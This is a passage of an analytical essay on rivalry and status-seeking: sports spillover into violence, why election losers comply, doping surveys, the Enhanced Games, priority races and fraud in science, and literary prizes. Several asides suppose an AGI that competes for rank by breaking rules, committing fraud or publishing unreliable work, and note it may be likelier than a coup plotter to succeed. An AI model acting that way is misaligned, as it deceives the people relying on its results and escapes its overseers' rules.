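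World Cup matches seem to hurt trade too. Dartmouth's *World Cup Contenders Beware* (2018) describes a follow-up study in which trade between two countries was 12 percent more likely to fall if they had met in the group stage. The figure was 17 percent where football was the most popular sport in both countries, although trade fell in only 43 percent of those cases. The researchers connect this with realistic conflict theory, the idea that competition between groups breeds hostility. The Robbers Cave experiment with boys at a summer camp made the theory famous.

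Both findings favour the view that rivalry spreads from contests to life outside them. They also count against the view that contests discharge rivalry, since a country should then be less hostile after a month of venting its national feeling.

### Football victories and conflict within countries

*Building Nations Through Shared Experiences* (Depetris-Chauvin, Durante and Campante, 2019), a study of African football, found a more encouraging result. It combined surveys of more than 37,000 people in 25 countries with the results of 69 official matches played by their national teams. It compared people interviewed in the 15 days after a match with people from the same country and language group interviewed in the 15 days before it. After a victory, fewer people said they felt more attached to their ethnic group than to their nation, and trust in other ethnic groups rose by 30 percent. The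 effect was larger after victories over traditional rivals and absent after friendly matches.

For violence, the researchers used the same kind of comparison as Bertoli. Their original sample had 49 cases in which a country barely qualified for the Africa Cup of Nations and 60 in which one barely failed. Over the following six months, the countries that had qualified saw 9 percent fewer violent political events.

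The team later found errors in its match data and in its choice of close cases. *Correction to “Building Nations through Shared Experiences”* (Campante, Depetris-Chauvin and Durante, 2024) lowers the estimated fall in ethnic identification from 37 to 29 percent and the estimated fall in conflict from 9 to about 8 percent. The main findings hold, but the one on conflict is not very secure. Its margin of error runs from almost no reduction to about 14 percent, and the corrected estimates from a model that counts events directly are not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The estimated reduction in events that the researchers class as ethnic conflict is smaller and also not significant at that level.

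The original paper found that victories had a larger effect where the team was more ethnically diverse, and suggested that this was because a mixed team shows different groups succeeding together. In the corrected data this difference is no longer statistically significant, so the support for that explanation is weaker too.

These results probably reflect a helpful kind of spillover, in which a shared victory made people feel more like members of one nation. They are not evidence of replacement, because the teams represented countries and ethnic groups were not settling their rivalry on the pitch. The same feeling could make people less friendly to foreigners, which is why Depetris-Chauvin and colleagues consider Bertoli's finding consistent with theirs. In their surveys, dislike of having immigrants or foreign workers as neighbours rose by about 10 percent after a victory, but the estimate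 is too imprecise to show whether victories have this effect.

Other research gives more reason to worry about how contests affect attitudes to outsiders. IE University's *Politics on the Podium* describes a study of African football in which winning, compared with losing, strengthened bonds between fellow citizens and worsened attitudes to refugees. *Sports nationalism and xenophobia* (Pinto, 2024) reports evidence that international matches cause xenophobia against immigrants in Germany.

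The World Cup and Africa Cup studies compare countries that narrowly qualified for a tournament with countries that narrowly missed it. Such comparisons cannot show whether there would be more fighting without the tournaments. If qualifying calms one country and elimination angers another, their levels of violence will differ even if the tournament barely changes the total.

### After the match, at home

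Studies of violence in the home can compare days with and without a match. Card and Dahl (2010), in *Family Violence and Football*, combined reports from more than 750 American police agencies over 12 seasons with the results of six professional football teams. To study the effect of unexpected losses, they used betting odds to measure what fans expected. When a team lost that bookmakers had favoured by four points or more, violence by men against wives and girlfriends at home rose by about 10 percent, roughly a third of the increase on a major holiday such as the Fourth of July.

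The rise came around the end of the game and was larger when the opponent was a traditional rival (20 percent, against 8 percent for other opponents). Losses in games that bookmakers expected to be close had little effect. Unexpected wins, the best possible result for fans, did not reduce violence. If watching a game reduced aggression, or if victory left fans content, we would expect at least a small reduction after these wins.

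A more recent study from England suggests a different cause. Ivandić, Kirchmaier and colleagues (2024), in *Football, Alcohol, and Domestic Abuse*, matched calls to the Greater Manchester Police with almost 800 games played by Manchester United and Manchester City between 2012 and 2019. Abuse between partners fell by 5 percent during the two hours of a game, then rose to a peak about ten to twelve hours after it. For most games, the day's total did not change. It increased when the game was early and the abuser had been drinking, presumably because an early kick-off gives people longer to drink. Whether the result was a surprise made no difference.

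The fall in abuse during the game is the only clear sign of replacement in any of this statistical work. Men don't attack their partners while they are watching football, but most of the abuse was only postponed until later in the day. Ivandić and colleagues conclude that alcohol matters more than emotion, though they can't rule out that the emotions of the game lead men to drink. The distinction matters for the hypothesis because, if drink is responsible, some of what looks like the spread of rivalry comes from customs that surround the contest. Later kick-offs could then reduce the abuse without any change to the game.

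Elections may have a similar effect on a much smaller scale. *Emotional Cues, Election Outcomes, and Intimate Partner Violence* estimates that incidents rose by 0.7 percent on election day in an American state that had backed the losing presidential candidate by one point.

Legal betting makes the spillover from sport worse. After a Supreme Court decision in 2018, 38 American states legalised sports betting at different times. *Sports Betting Legalization Amplifies Emotional Cues & Intimate Partner Violence* (Arnesen and Matsuzawa, 2025) uses these differences to repeat Card and Dahl's analysis with and without legal betting. In data from 2011 to 2022, legal betting made the effect of an unexpected defeat on intimate partner violence between 6 and 10 percentage points larger, depending on the estimate. The increase was greater where people could bet by phone and on Sundays just after payday.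 In the raw averages, violence was 19 percent higher on days of unexpected defeat where betting was legal, and 3.6 percent higher where it was not.

Those averages leave out the controls in the full analysis, but they suggest that the original 10 percent may overstate the effect of defeat on fans who have not bet on the game. A bet gives the result a consequence outside the contest, which a bounded arena is supposed to prevent. Keeping bets out would probably help but would not remove the problem, because Card and Dahl found their effect in seasons when almost no state allowed such betting. The people harmed as a result of those defeats were not playing, and the rules of football did not cover what happened to them.

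## What keeps contestants to the rules?

National elections are the main case in which people accept a defeat they might be able to overturn. A referee doesn't have to be stronger than the footballer he sends off, because the league and, if necessary, the police will back him. But a government that loses an election commands the police itself, and usually the army too. If it leaves office, no stronger power has forced it out, whereas the French nobles and English rebels of the last section did face a stronger power.

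### Why losers go home

In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, a 1999 chapter, the political scientist Adam Przeworski imagines a country that chooses its government by tossing a coin, not necessarily a fair one. The government stays if the coin lands heads and leaves if it lands tails, so nobody there can say that the result expresses the will of the people. The winners take the larger share of whatever there is to divide, within constitutional limits, and the losers get the rest. The winners must toss the coin again when their term ends.

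Both sides may still do best by obeying the coin toss. The loser would gain in the short run by rebelling, but does better to wait if it has a good enough chance of winning later and winning is worth enough. The winner would like to skip the next toss, but that could provoke a rebellion. When each side prefers to obey as long as the other does, the arrangement is self-enforcing, meaning it can last without a higher authority to punish breaches.

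In Przeworski's formal model, the winner's share is *x*, which is more than half, and the government's chance of winning the next toss is *e*. The winner can expect *x* now plus the present value of carrying on under the same rules, written *V*<sub>W</sub>(*e*, *x*). The loser can expect 1 − *x* now plus *V*<sub>L</sub>(1 − *e*, *x*). The system holds if each side's total is larger than what it could expect from a violent conflict. A government that rigs the coin until *e* is close to 1 puts the system at risk, because the loser then has almost no chance of winning the next toss.

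Przeworski argues that parties that know roughly who would win a fight still hold elections, instead of dividing everything in proportion to their strength, because no agreement can cover every situation in advance. Whoever decided the cases it left out could use that power to weaken the other side, and then tear up the agreement. So the parties write down what they can and take turns deciding the rest.

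Real countries vote instead of tossing coins, and Przeworski thinks this helps because a count of votes is also a rough count of who would fight on each side. The losers learn how many people would oppose them, and the winners learn how much resistance they would meet if they cancelled the next election. He concedes that votes are a poor guide to the outcome of a war once fighting depends on professional soldiers and equipment.

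None of this requires the parties to believe in democracy. Przeworski (2024), in *Why do Political Parties Obey the Election Results*, argues that self-interest is enough to explain their obedience and that cultural explanations are "highly unlikely". The second claim is harder to accept than the first, because obedience alone can't show which explanation is right. A politician who has calculated that a coup would fail behaves just like one who would never consider a coup. Przeworski himself has described a secure democracy as one where nobody can imagine acting outside its institutions and "all the losers want to do is to try again" (quoted in Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses*). The self-interest explanation assumes that losers weigh up whether to break the rules, which people who can't imagine breaking them don't do.

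### How handing over power becomes routine

Peaceful handovers of power are historically rare. *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (Przeworski, 2014) covers about 3,000 elections between 1788 and 2008. The first in which one party peacefully replaced another was in the United States in 1801. By 2008, 68 countries, including China and Russia, had never had such a handover. Even since the Second World War, power has changed hands through 555 elections and 320 coups, according to slides from Przeworski's lecture *Democracy* (2024).

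The first handover of power through elections is the hardest. In periods of regular elections uninterrupted by a coup or civil war, the first change of government took an average of nine elections, the second another 3.4, and the third another 2.3. Governments seldom lost the early elections, and when they did, they often stayed in office.

Przeworski explains the pattern by rulers' uncertainty. Before anyone has given up power, a ruler cannot tell whether his opponents will let him live in peace. Przeworski once told a reformer in the Polish communist party that the party would lose a competitive election, and the reformer replied that the important question was "what we would lose." Once one government has left office and its leaders are still free and running for election, the next has less to fear.

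Elections also became less likely to break down as changes of government accumulated. Germany's period of regular elections ended in 1933 after three changes, Chile's in 1973 after five, and Italy's in 1922 after six. No period with more than six changes broke down, unless one counts the fall of France in 1940, which would raise the maximum to nine.

Przeworski calls the habit "addictive", but the figures can't quite establish that, because countries that reach a sixth handover may have been safer places to lose an election from the start, perhaps because they were richer. In the data Przeworski used in 1999, a democracy with an income per person below $1,000 (in 1985 dollars) could expect to last about eight years, while no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina in 1976, at $6,055. Rich countries might therefore have more handovers and fewer coups without the handovers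 preventing the coups.

Two other findings in the 1999 chapter fit the coin-toss argument better. Democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature, which presumably left its opponents with poor prospects. Presidential democracies also lasted 21 years on average, compared with 72 for parliamentary ones. Przeworski suspects this is because sitting presidents are hard to beat. Of those who could run again and did, two-thirds won.

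### A president who changed his mind

Yahya Jammeh took power in the Gambia in a coup in 1994 and then won four elections. On 1 December 2016 he lost the fifth to Adama Barrow. He conceded on television the next day and wished Barrow well. A few days later, a leading member of Barrow's coalition said publicly that Jammeh would face prosecution within a year. On 9 December Jammeh rejected the result and called for a new election.

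Neighbouring states tried to persuade Jammeh to leave and then assembled an army. Barrow took his oath on 19 January at the Gambian embassy in Senegal, and troops from Senegal crossed the border the same day. Jammeh flew into exile in Equatorial Guinea two days later.

Jammeh blamed errors by the electoral commission, which had corrected its count and narrowed Barrow's lead, so the threat of prosecution may not be why he changed his mind. But the order of events fits the Polish reformer's remark well. No Gambian government had ever lost power through an election, and Jammeh had just heard that he might be prosecuted if he gave it up. The foreign troops made his refusal hopeless, and exile let him leave office without going to prison.

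### Comparing obedience with a breach

To separate the things that changed for Jammeh, suppose a contestant must choose between following the rules and breaking them, and cares only about the consequences.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance of winning within the rules | 0.5 |
| *W* | Value of winning | 10 |
| *L* | Value of losing and competing again | 4 |
| *s* | Chance that breaking the rules succeeds | 0.1 |
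| *V* | Value of the rank gained that way | 20 |
| *K* | Penalty if it fails | 10 |

Complying is worth *pW* + (1 − *p*)*L*, which with these numbers is 5 + 2 = 7. Breaking the rules is worth *sV* − (1 − *s*)*K*, which is 2 − 9 = −7. The contestant therefore complies, even though successful rule-breaking would bring twice as much as an honest win.

I made up the numbers in this model to illustrate whether increasing each quantity favors keeping or breaking the rules. With the other values unchanged, breaking the rules becomes the better choice once its chance of success passes about 57 percent.

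For a contestant who has already lost, complying is worth only *L*. If *L* is 4, complying still beats breaking the rules, which is worth −7. This is Przeworski's point about losers who expect another chance. But if losing means prison, *L* might be −10, and breaking the rules is then the better option, even though it will fail nine times out of ten. A harsher penalty for cheating would help, but so would making losing less harmful, which is often easier to arrange.

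The comparison leaves out players like Suits's Jones, who wants to reach his destination by the permitted route and would get nothing he wanted by cheating. It also treats *p*, a contestant's chance of winning honestly, as fixed, although it depends on how many of her rivals are cheating. And *s* was low because most people who try to seize a country fail, but an AGI, or even an athlete who cheats, may be more likely to succeed.

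### Sabotage for nothing but rank

Economists call a contest a tournament when pay depends on rank. In 1989 the economist Edward Lazear pointed out that employees in a tournament can get ahead by doing better or by making a colleague do worse, and that a bigger gap between the prizes encourages both. He concluded that a firm may benefit from narrowing the gap if its workers can damage one another's work.

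Narrower pay gaps should reduce sabotage if people sabotage one another for money. In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013) tested whether people would do it when rank brought no money. They put 585 students in Rennes and Lyon into groups of three, which changed every round, and paid each student one euro a round regardless of what they did. The students had up to two minutes to turn numbers into letters using a key. The task was deliberately dull, and they could read magazines instead.

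Students who saw only their own scores solved an average of about 23 items a round. When the screen also showed the scores of the other two, the average rose to nearly 29, although a higher rank earned them no money. The share of students who did no work at all fell from 7.8 percent to 0.6 percent.

In some sessions, students could then spend part of their wage to change the ranking. One version let them buy extra points for themselves, and another let them anonymously remove points from others. Each point cost a twentieth of the round's wage. In a typical round, only 15 percent bought points and 7 percent sabotaged someone. But over ten rounds, about 35 percent of the students in each version used the option at least once. When the screen also gave the winner a gold medal and the loser a donkey's hat, the share who sabotaged someone at least once rose to 51 percent.

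The saboteurs mostly targeted whoever ranked just above them, which suggests that they wanted the higher place and weren't just acting out of spite. When competing against people from their own school, students were less likely to sabotage them but more likely to buy points for themselves, so a shared identity made the rivalry less destructive but no weaker.

Sabotage removed most of the benefit of ranking. The average final score fell to about 25, mostly because students solved fewer items. Students who never sabotaged anyone scored lower even in rounds when nobody had sabotaged them. Charness and colleagues think the hostile atmosphere discouraged them, but people who care little about rank may also put little effort into decoding letters.

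Strictly speaking, nobody in this experiment cheated, because the researchers offered both options on the screen, punished neither, and let rivals see when someone had bought points. The results therefore show what people will pay for rank they haven't earned, not how many would break a rule to get it. Students who met in later rounds saw how often each person had come first or last, but not how, so a bought win still improved a student's record.

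Lazear's remedy of equalising pay would not prevent this kind of sabotage. A contest for status must rank its contestants, and someone with a status drive wants the high rank itself, even if everyone is paid the same. To prevent sabotage, the organiser would have to keep contestants from touching one another's work, as separate lanes keep sprinters apart.

### Doping and the chance of getting caught

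Athletes in separate lanes can still take drugs. The World Anti-Doping Agency oversees tests on several hundred thousand samples a year, and 1 to 2 percent come back positive. For *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018), Rolf Ulrich, Harrison Pope and colleagues surveyed 2,167 competitors at the 2011 world athletics championships in Daegu and the 2011 Pan-Arab Games in Doha to find out how many athletes were really doping.

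Athletes have good reason to lie about doping, so the survey described in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) made it impossible to tell from a single answer whether an athlete had doped. Each athlete thought of someone whose date of birth they knew, without saying who. If the birthday fell in the first ten days of a month, they answered whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise they answered whether they had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. The researchers saw the yes or no but not which question it answered.

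They could still work out how many athletes had doped. About a third of athletes would get the harmless question, and half of those would truthfully say yes. So if nobody had doped, about one answer in six would be yes, and any yes answers above that had to come from dopers.

The researchers estimated by this method that 43.6 percent of athletes in Daegu and 57.1 percent in Doha had doped in the past year. After allowing for possible careless or dishonest answers, they put the figures at no less than 30 and 45 percent.

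Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden figures*, estimated much lower rates for the same two events, 21.2 and 10.6 percent. They used a different survey, in which athletes read five statements, four about a birthday and one about doping, and reported how many were true. But the same method put the use of dietary supplements in Doha at 8.6 percent, whereas other research on elite athletes suggests about 70 percent. Ulrich and colleagues argue that athletes lost count because they had to keep the total in their heads. They have their own earlier work to defend, and their alternative analysis fits the answers only about as well overall as the original. Still, the implausibly low supplement figure makes the low doping figures hard to trust.

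On any of the estimates, tests caught few of these athletes. The University of Tübingen, where Ulrich works, reports that 0.5 percent of tests were positive in Daegu and 3.6 percent in Doha. A doper in Daegu may have had a better chance of ever getting caught than the roughly one in a hundred these figures suggest, because someone who took drugs in winter could be clean by August, and athletes also face tests between competitions. The surveys are 15 years old, and testing may have improved since. But in 2011 an athlete thinking about doping had little reason to expect that a test at the championships would expose it.

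Undetected doping also gives clean athletes more reason to dope, even when the rules and tests stay the same. If her rivals' doping cuts a clean sprinter's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.1, the value of complying in the earlier comparison falls from 7 to 4.6.

Even by the highest estimate, more than half of the athletes in Daegu had not doped in the past year. Fear of tests seems unlikely to be the only reason. Some were presumably worried about their health, and some may have wanted to beat their rivals at the sport rather than just appear to.

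### Starting another contest

Contestants who dislike a rule can also leave openly and compete elsewhere. In May 2026 Las Vegas hosted the first Enhanced Games, a swimming, sprinting and weightlifting competition that allows drugs banned in ordinary sport. Businessmen founded it, not athletes. Oetiker (2026), in *Enhanced Games end with only one new world record*, reports that the founder, Aron D'Souza, considers the fight against doping hypocritical because he believes 99 percent of athletes would dope anyway. That figure is far above the highest survey estimate.

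The organisers said that 38 of the 42 athletes had used performance-enhancing drugs under medical supervision. Winners received $250,000, with another $1 million for beating a world record. Only the swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev earned the bonus, by swimming the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds when the record was 20.88. According to SRF's *Rekord wird nicht anerkannt*, the organisers also allowed swimsuits banned from ordinary competitions since 2010, so drugs may not explain his time.

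The Los Angeles Times' *Enhanced Games' juiced athletes fizzle, break few records in Las Vegas* (2026) reports that the winners of both 100-metre sprints said they had taken no drugs. Fred Kerley won the men's race in 9.97 seconds, which would have put him last in the 2024 Olympic final. There were too few athletes, and the fields were too uneven, for the results to show much about how well the drugs work. But they show that some athletes came for reasons other than the freedom to dope, and money is an obvious one.

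Athletes at the Enhanced Games didn't have to hide their drug use, because doping wasn't cheating there. In Suits's terms, they were playing a different game with its own constitutive rules. But a new contest can't make people admire its winners just by paying them, and the organisers still relied on the old game to make theirs matter. They paid their largest bonus for beating records set in ordinary competition. The governing bodies don't recognise Gkolomeev's time, and Sebastian Coe, the president of World Athletics, said that no one in athletics takes the event seriously, as Mata (2026) reports in *Enhanced Games 2026*.

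A rival contest can also weaken the penalties in the original one. Kerley is serving a two-year suspension from ordinary athletics until August 2027, according to EssentiallySports' *Olympic Silver Medalist Fred Kerley Hints at Starting Doping*. A ban is less of a deterrent to a sprinter who can earn $250,000 elsewhere while it lasts. If the penalty in the earlier comparison fell from 10 to 2, breaking the rules would be worthwhile once the chance of success passed 41 percent, rather than 57 percent.

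Governing bodies can punish contestants who leave. In 2025 World Aquatics, which runs international swimming, adopted a rule that lets it exclude people who take part in events that allow doping. Some swimmers are interested in these events anyway. Hunter Armstrong, who won the 50 metres backstroke at the Enhanced Games in Las Vegas and said he raced clean, claims that eight members of the national team have asked him how to enter the next edition (Stewart, 2026, *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games*).

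The company behind the Enhanced Games lost almost $62 million in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $17.7 million, and Cadena 3's *Los Juegos Mejorados* raises doubts about whether it can afford to hold the games every year. EssentiallySports reports that the company has nevertheless raised its bonus for breaking the men's 100-metre record to $10 million for 2027. In August the sprinter Fred Kerley announced that he was starting life as an "Enhanced athlete", though he did not say what he would be taking.

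## What does the pursuit of rank do to science and art?

Many people rely on what scientists find, so an AGI that competed for rank in science could do a great deal of good. But any errors it made or fraud it committed to get ahead would also spread to everyone who used its results. Rivalry that distorts a race does limited damage, because few people outside athletics depend on how fast a sprinter runs.

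### Credit for being first

Scientists who do basic research usually can't sell their discoveries. Once they publish, anyone may use the results, but the discoverer keeps the credit. In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton described recognition as the only property right scientists have in their work. Under the priority rule, credit goes to whoever announces a discovery first. Someone who reaches the same result independently a month later is supposed to get little or none.

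Merton collected examples from three centuries of scientists quarrelling over who had discovered something first. In the best known, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each claimed to have invented calculus. Newton was president of the Royal Society when it appointed a committee to settle the matter in 1712, and he secretly drafted the report that found in his favour.

Merton doubted that vanity explained these disputes. Shy, modest men such as the chemist Henry Cavendish got drawn into them, and friends with nothing to gain often fought harder than the discoverers. He concluded that scientists learn to care about priority because science values originality so highly.

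It is also harder to tell who came first in science than in a footrace. Gross, in *Do disputes over priority tell us anything about science?*, argues that there is no objective moment of discovery, and that scientists decide afterwards what counts as a discovery by how they interpret one another's articles. His example is the conflict between Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally over who discovered the brain hormone TRF. Someone competing for scientific rank can therefore get ahead by influencing how people tell the story, as Newton did.

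### How credit-seekers divide the work

The philosopher Kitcher (1990) asks in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* whether scientists with "baser motives" might discover more as a group than scientists who care only about the truth. He worries that truth-seekers will all work on the same theory. If the evidence favours one theory by 51 to 49, each has a reason to choose it, and nobody works on the one that is almost as likely to be right.

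A stubborn minority can be valuable even when the evidence against it is stronger. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no available force could move a continent. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they did.

Kitcher imagines a community of chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule and can choose between two methods. If they all use the more promising one and it fails, nobody finds the structure. In a neighbouring country, the chemists are "ruthless egoists" who want the prize for the discovery. He assumes that if a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of winning. An egoist then has a reason to avoid a crowded method, because the more people use it, the smaller her chance of winning if it succeeds.

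In a small example, four researchers each choose between methods A and B. Each additional person raises a method's chance of success, but by less than the one before. Everyone who used a successful method shares the credit equally, so each researcher's expected credit is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it.

| People using the method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
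| Chance that A succeeds | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Expected credit for each person on A | 0.50 | 0.325 | 0.233 | 0.18 |
| Chance that B succeeds | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Expected credit for each person on B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Truth-seekers who pick the better method all choose A, and the group succeeds with probability 0.72. Credit-seekers wouldn't all stay on A, because each of the four expects 0.18 in credit there and could expect 0.40 by moving to B alone. The three left on A would then expect 0.233 each, so another would gain by moving to B, where two people expect 0.25 each.

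With two people on each method, nobody gains by switching. Someone on A expects 0.325 and would get only 0.18 as the third person on B, while someone on B expects 0.25 and would get 0.233 as the third person on A. The group fails only if both methods fail. If the methods are independent, the chance of that is 0.35 × 0.50, or 0.175, so the group succeeds with probability 0.825. No other division of the four does better.

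Kitcher's own algebra assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, which these numbers are too high to allow, but the rule for moving is his. If *n* of *N* researchers use method A, one of them gains by switching to B when

*p*<sub>B</sub>(*N* − *n* + 1) / (*N* − *n* + 1) > *p*<sub>A</sub>(*n*) / *n*

where *p*<sub>A</sub>(*n*) is the chance that A succeeds with *n* people working on it. He shows that when both methods respond quickly to extra workers, a community of egoists settles near the split in which each method's share of the workers matches its share of the total promise. If the methods are about equally promising, this is close to the best possible division.

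Egoists can also stay on one method when some would do better by switching together. Suppose a lone researcher on B has only a 0.10 chance of success, perhaps because the method needs two people, and the other numbers stay the same. When everyone is on A and expects 0.18, nobody will switch alone, but two people who switched together would expect 0.25 each. Kitcher points out that the head of a laboratory can arrange this by moving a whole team at once, so a little "local autocracy" may help.

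The priority rule doesn't share credit in quite this way, because a method gets no credit if the other succeeds first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Michael Strevens (2003) explains the rule as a way to distribute effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. He argues that it works especially well when a second success would add little to the first, which he considers typical of science.

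In the example, the priority rule makes B slightly less attractive. Suppose that only the first method to succeed earns credit, and that when both would succeed, each is equally likely to be first. With two people on each method, someone on B now expects about 0.169 in credit and would expect 0.187 after switching to A. The group settles with three people on A and one on B, and its probability of success is 0.82, almost as good as before.

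The argument is a weaker defence of status-seeking than it first appears. Kitcher's truth-seekers do badly because they ignore what their colleagues are doing. A researcher who wanted the *group* to find the answer, and could see that three others were already working on A, would choose B without any thought of a prize. Kitcher acknowledges this possibility but calls it an "altruistic ideal" of rationality and doubts that real people fully live up to it. If designers could give an AGI that ideal, it would try neglected methods without needing a status drive.

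### How much the winner takes

Scientists have more reason to race if the runner-up gets nothing. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured what the runner-up gets in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require them to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank before publication, and the bank usually keeps it hidden for two to six months. Two teams can therefore finish the same structure without knowing about each other.

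Between 1999 and 2017 there were 1,611 of these races. The second team to publish received 21 percent fewer citations than the first, which left it with 44 percent of the pair's total. Most of the difference came from second teams publishing in less prestigious journals. Within the same journal, the gap was only 4 percent.

Losing did more lasting harm to novices than to veterans. Scientists on losing teams received 20 percent fewer citations to their later work overall, with a drop of 34 percent for novices and 16 percent for veterans. Reputation also affected how much credit each laboratory got for the race itself. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one got 65 percent of the citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46 percent.

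Structural biologists think being beaten to publication is much worse and more common than it is. In Hill and Stein's survey, 822 of them expected, on average, that a beaten paper would receive 59 percent fewer citations than the winner's. They put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27 percent, when the data suggest 3 percent. If fear of losing makes scientists rush, the actual stakes explain only part of their haste. Telling them the true odds might slow them down without any change to the rules.

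### What racing does to the work

People have long complained that priority rewards haste. Charles Darwin objected to the custom of attaching the first describer's name to a species because he thought it encouraged "hasty and careless work". The complaint is hard to test in most fields because nobody has an objective measure of how carefully a scientist did an experiment.

Structural biology has such a measure, since the Protein Data Bank scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) estimated how much acclaim each structure promised by predicting how often other scientists would cite it. They based these predictions on facts available before the work began, such as the organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed the protein. They then compared the Data Bank scores of structures near the top of the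 predicted citation range with those of structures near the bottom.

The promising structures had a roughly 10 percent chance of being in a race, compared with 6 percent for the others. Scientists finished the promising ones about two and a half months sooner, but at a quality 0.7 standard deviations lower. The structures other researchers most wanted to use were therefore the ones scientists had worked out least well.

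When Hill and Stein controlled for the size of the molecules, the quality gap shrank by only about a tenth, so it doesn't seem to arise mainly because important proteins are harder to work out. The gap also doesn't seem to come from careless scientists choosing the glamorous projects, because the same senior researchers produced lower-quality work on their more promising proteins.

Better evidence comes from scientists with less reason to race. Structural genomics groups receive public money to fill gaps in the catalogue of known protein structures, and they publish papers on only about a fifth of the structures they solve, compared with more than four-fifths for other laboratories. In these groups, quality fell less steeply as the promise of the protein rose. If difficulty alone explained the decline, it should have been about as steep as in other laboratories. The comparison isn't perfect,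 because the groups tend to work on smaller and less promising proteins, but it agrees with a survey experiment that covered several sciences. Researchers who read that a project was very competitive expected to work faster and make fewer quality checks.

Later teams made up for most of the lost quality, usually by doing a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since the bank opened in 1971, assuming $120,000 a structure. Other assumptions about the price of an experiment widen the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. But other scientists got the first version of an important structure a little earlier, which can be worth a lot when the protein belongs to a new virus.

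These scientists rushed even though anyone could look up the quality of their work. In *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable* (2018), the philosopher Remco Heesen considers what happens when readers can't judge quality so easily. In his model, a scientist who wants credit decides how fast to work. Working faster produces more papers, but other scientists can reproduce fewer of the results. Journal reviewers can't reliably tell which results will hold up, so she gets credit for some that won't. Much of the harm from her errors falls on other people, so she works faster than is best for science as a whole.

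Everyone in Heesen's model is honest and rational. An AGI that wanted credit could therefore follow every rule against fraud and still publish too early if its judges couldn't check its work quickly.

### Fraud

The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright argues in *On Fraud* (2017) that a sincere wish to spread the truth may lead scientists to commit more fraud than a self-interested desire for credit does. A scientist may be convinced of a theory but, by bad luck, get an experimental result that contradicts it. If she wants her colleagues to believe what she thinks is true, she has a reason to report the result she thinks she should have got. A scientist who wants only credit has less reason to risk her reputation for a theory that may be wrong.

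Bright's argument applies to people who care about what others end up believing but do not object to deceiving them along the way. A scientist who also cared about being honest would report the bad result. So the argument gives no reason to prefer a status drive to honesty, but it implies that designers could not prevent fraud just by replacing the desire for credit with a desire to promote the truth.

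Gopalakrishna and colleagues estimated in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (2022) that about 8 percent of researchers in the Netherlands had fabricated or falsified research at least once in the previous three years. They surveyed 6,813 researchers, using a randomised method similar to the one in the doping surveys. Only about a fifth of the people they invited took part, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

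In one survey, researchers were less likely to commit misconduct if they thought reviewers were likely to detect it or if they subscribed more strongly to the norms of science. Those who reported more pressure to publish were more likely to make frequent use of questionable practices that fall short of fraud, such as leaving out inconvenient details. The survey can't show whether the pressure caused this behavior, since researchers who use such practices may, for example, blame the pressure afterwards.

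Fraud has also become a business, in which companies called paper mills produce fake or worthless papers and sell places on their author lists. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* (2025), Richardson and colleagues estimate that the number of suspected paper-mill articles has been doubling every year and a half, while the scientific literature as a whole doubles about every 15 years.

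Most buyers are probably not seeking fame. A doctor who needs two publications for a promotion would rather nobody read them closely. Fraud in pursuit of fame is riskier because people try to repeat important findings. Hwang Woo-suk became a national hero in South Korea after claiming in 2004 and 2005 to have obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. By January 2006, his university had found that he had fabricated the evidence, and *Science* had retracted both papers. The growth of paper mills therefore has more to do with employers who count publications than with the priority rule. It is closer to Nguyen's value capture, because the number of publications replaces good research as the goal.

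### Prizes without a finish line

Later experiments can show that a published protein structure is wrong, however famous the people who published it. Art has no such check, so if a jury gives its prize to the wrong novel, critics can complain but nobody can prove that the jury made a mistake.

One result is the growth of cultural prizes, which the literary scholar James English describes in *The Economy of Prestige* (2005). Their number grew enormously over the twentieth century, and one prize often gave people a reason to start another. In 1904, a year after the first Prix Goncourt, a group of women writers in Paris founded what became the Prix Femina, with an all-female jury, because they expected the men of the Goncourt to overlook female novelists. The Booker Prize's all-male shortlist of 1991 similarly led to the Orange Prize for fiction by women, first awarded in 1996.

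Starting a rival prize is easier in literature than in sport. The organisers of the Enhanced Games still had to measure their swimmers against the old records, but the founders of a book prize can say that the existing juries have bad taste. English also thinks that scandal helps prizes more than it hurts them, because a critic who complains that the wrong book won still assumes that the right book should have won the prize.

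Adding more prizes creates more winners but doesn't necessarily make rivalry less intense, because people rank the prizes too. A novelist who has won a regional award may still want the Booker, which usually has only one winner a year.

Things unrelated to merit can also sway juries. The economists Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours studied the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Brussels in *Expert Opinion and Compensation* (2003). Twelve finalists play over six evenings in an order drawn by lot. Pianists who played on the first evening tended to finish lower than those who played later. Because the order was random, only chance could have put the better pianists later. One likely reason for the lower rankings is that all the finalists play a new concerto composed for the competition, which the jury barely knows on the first night.

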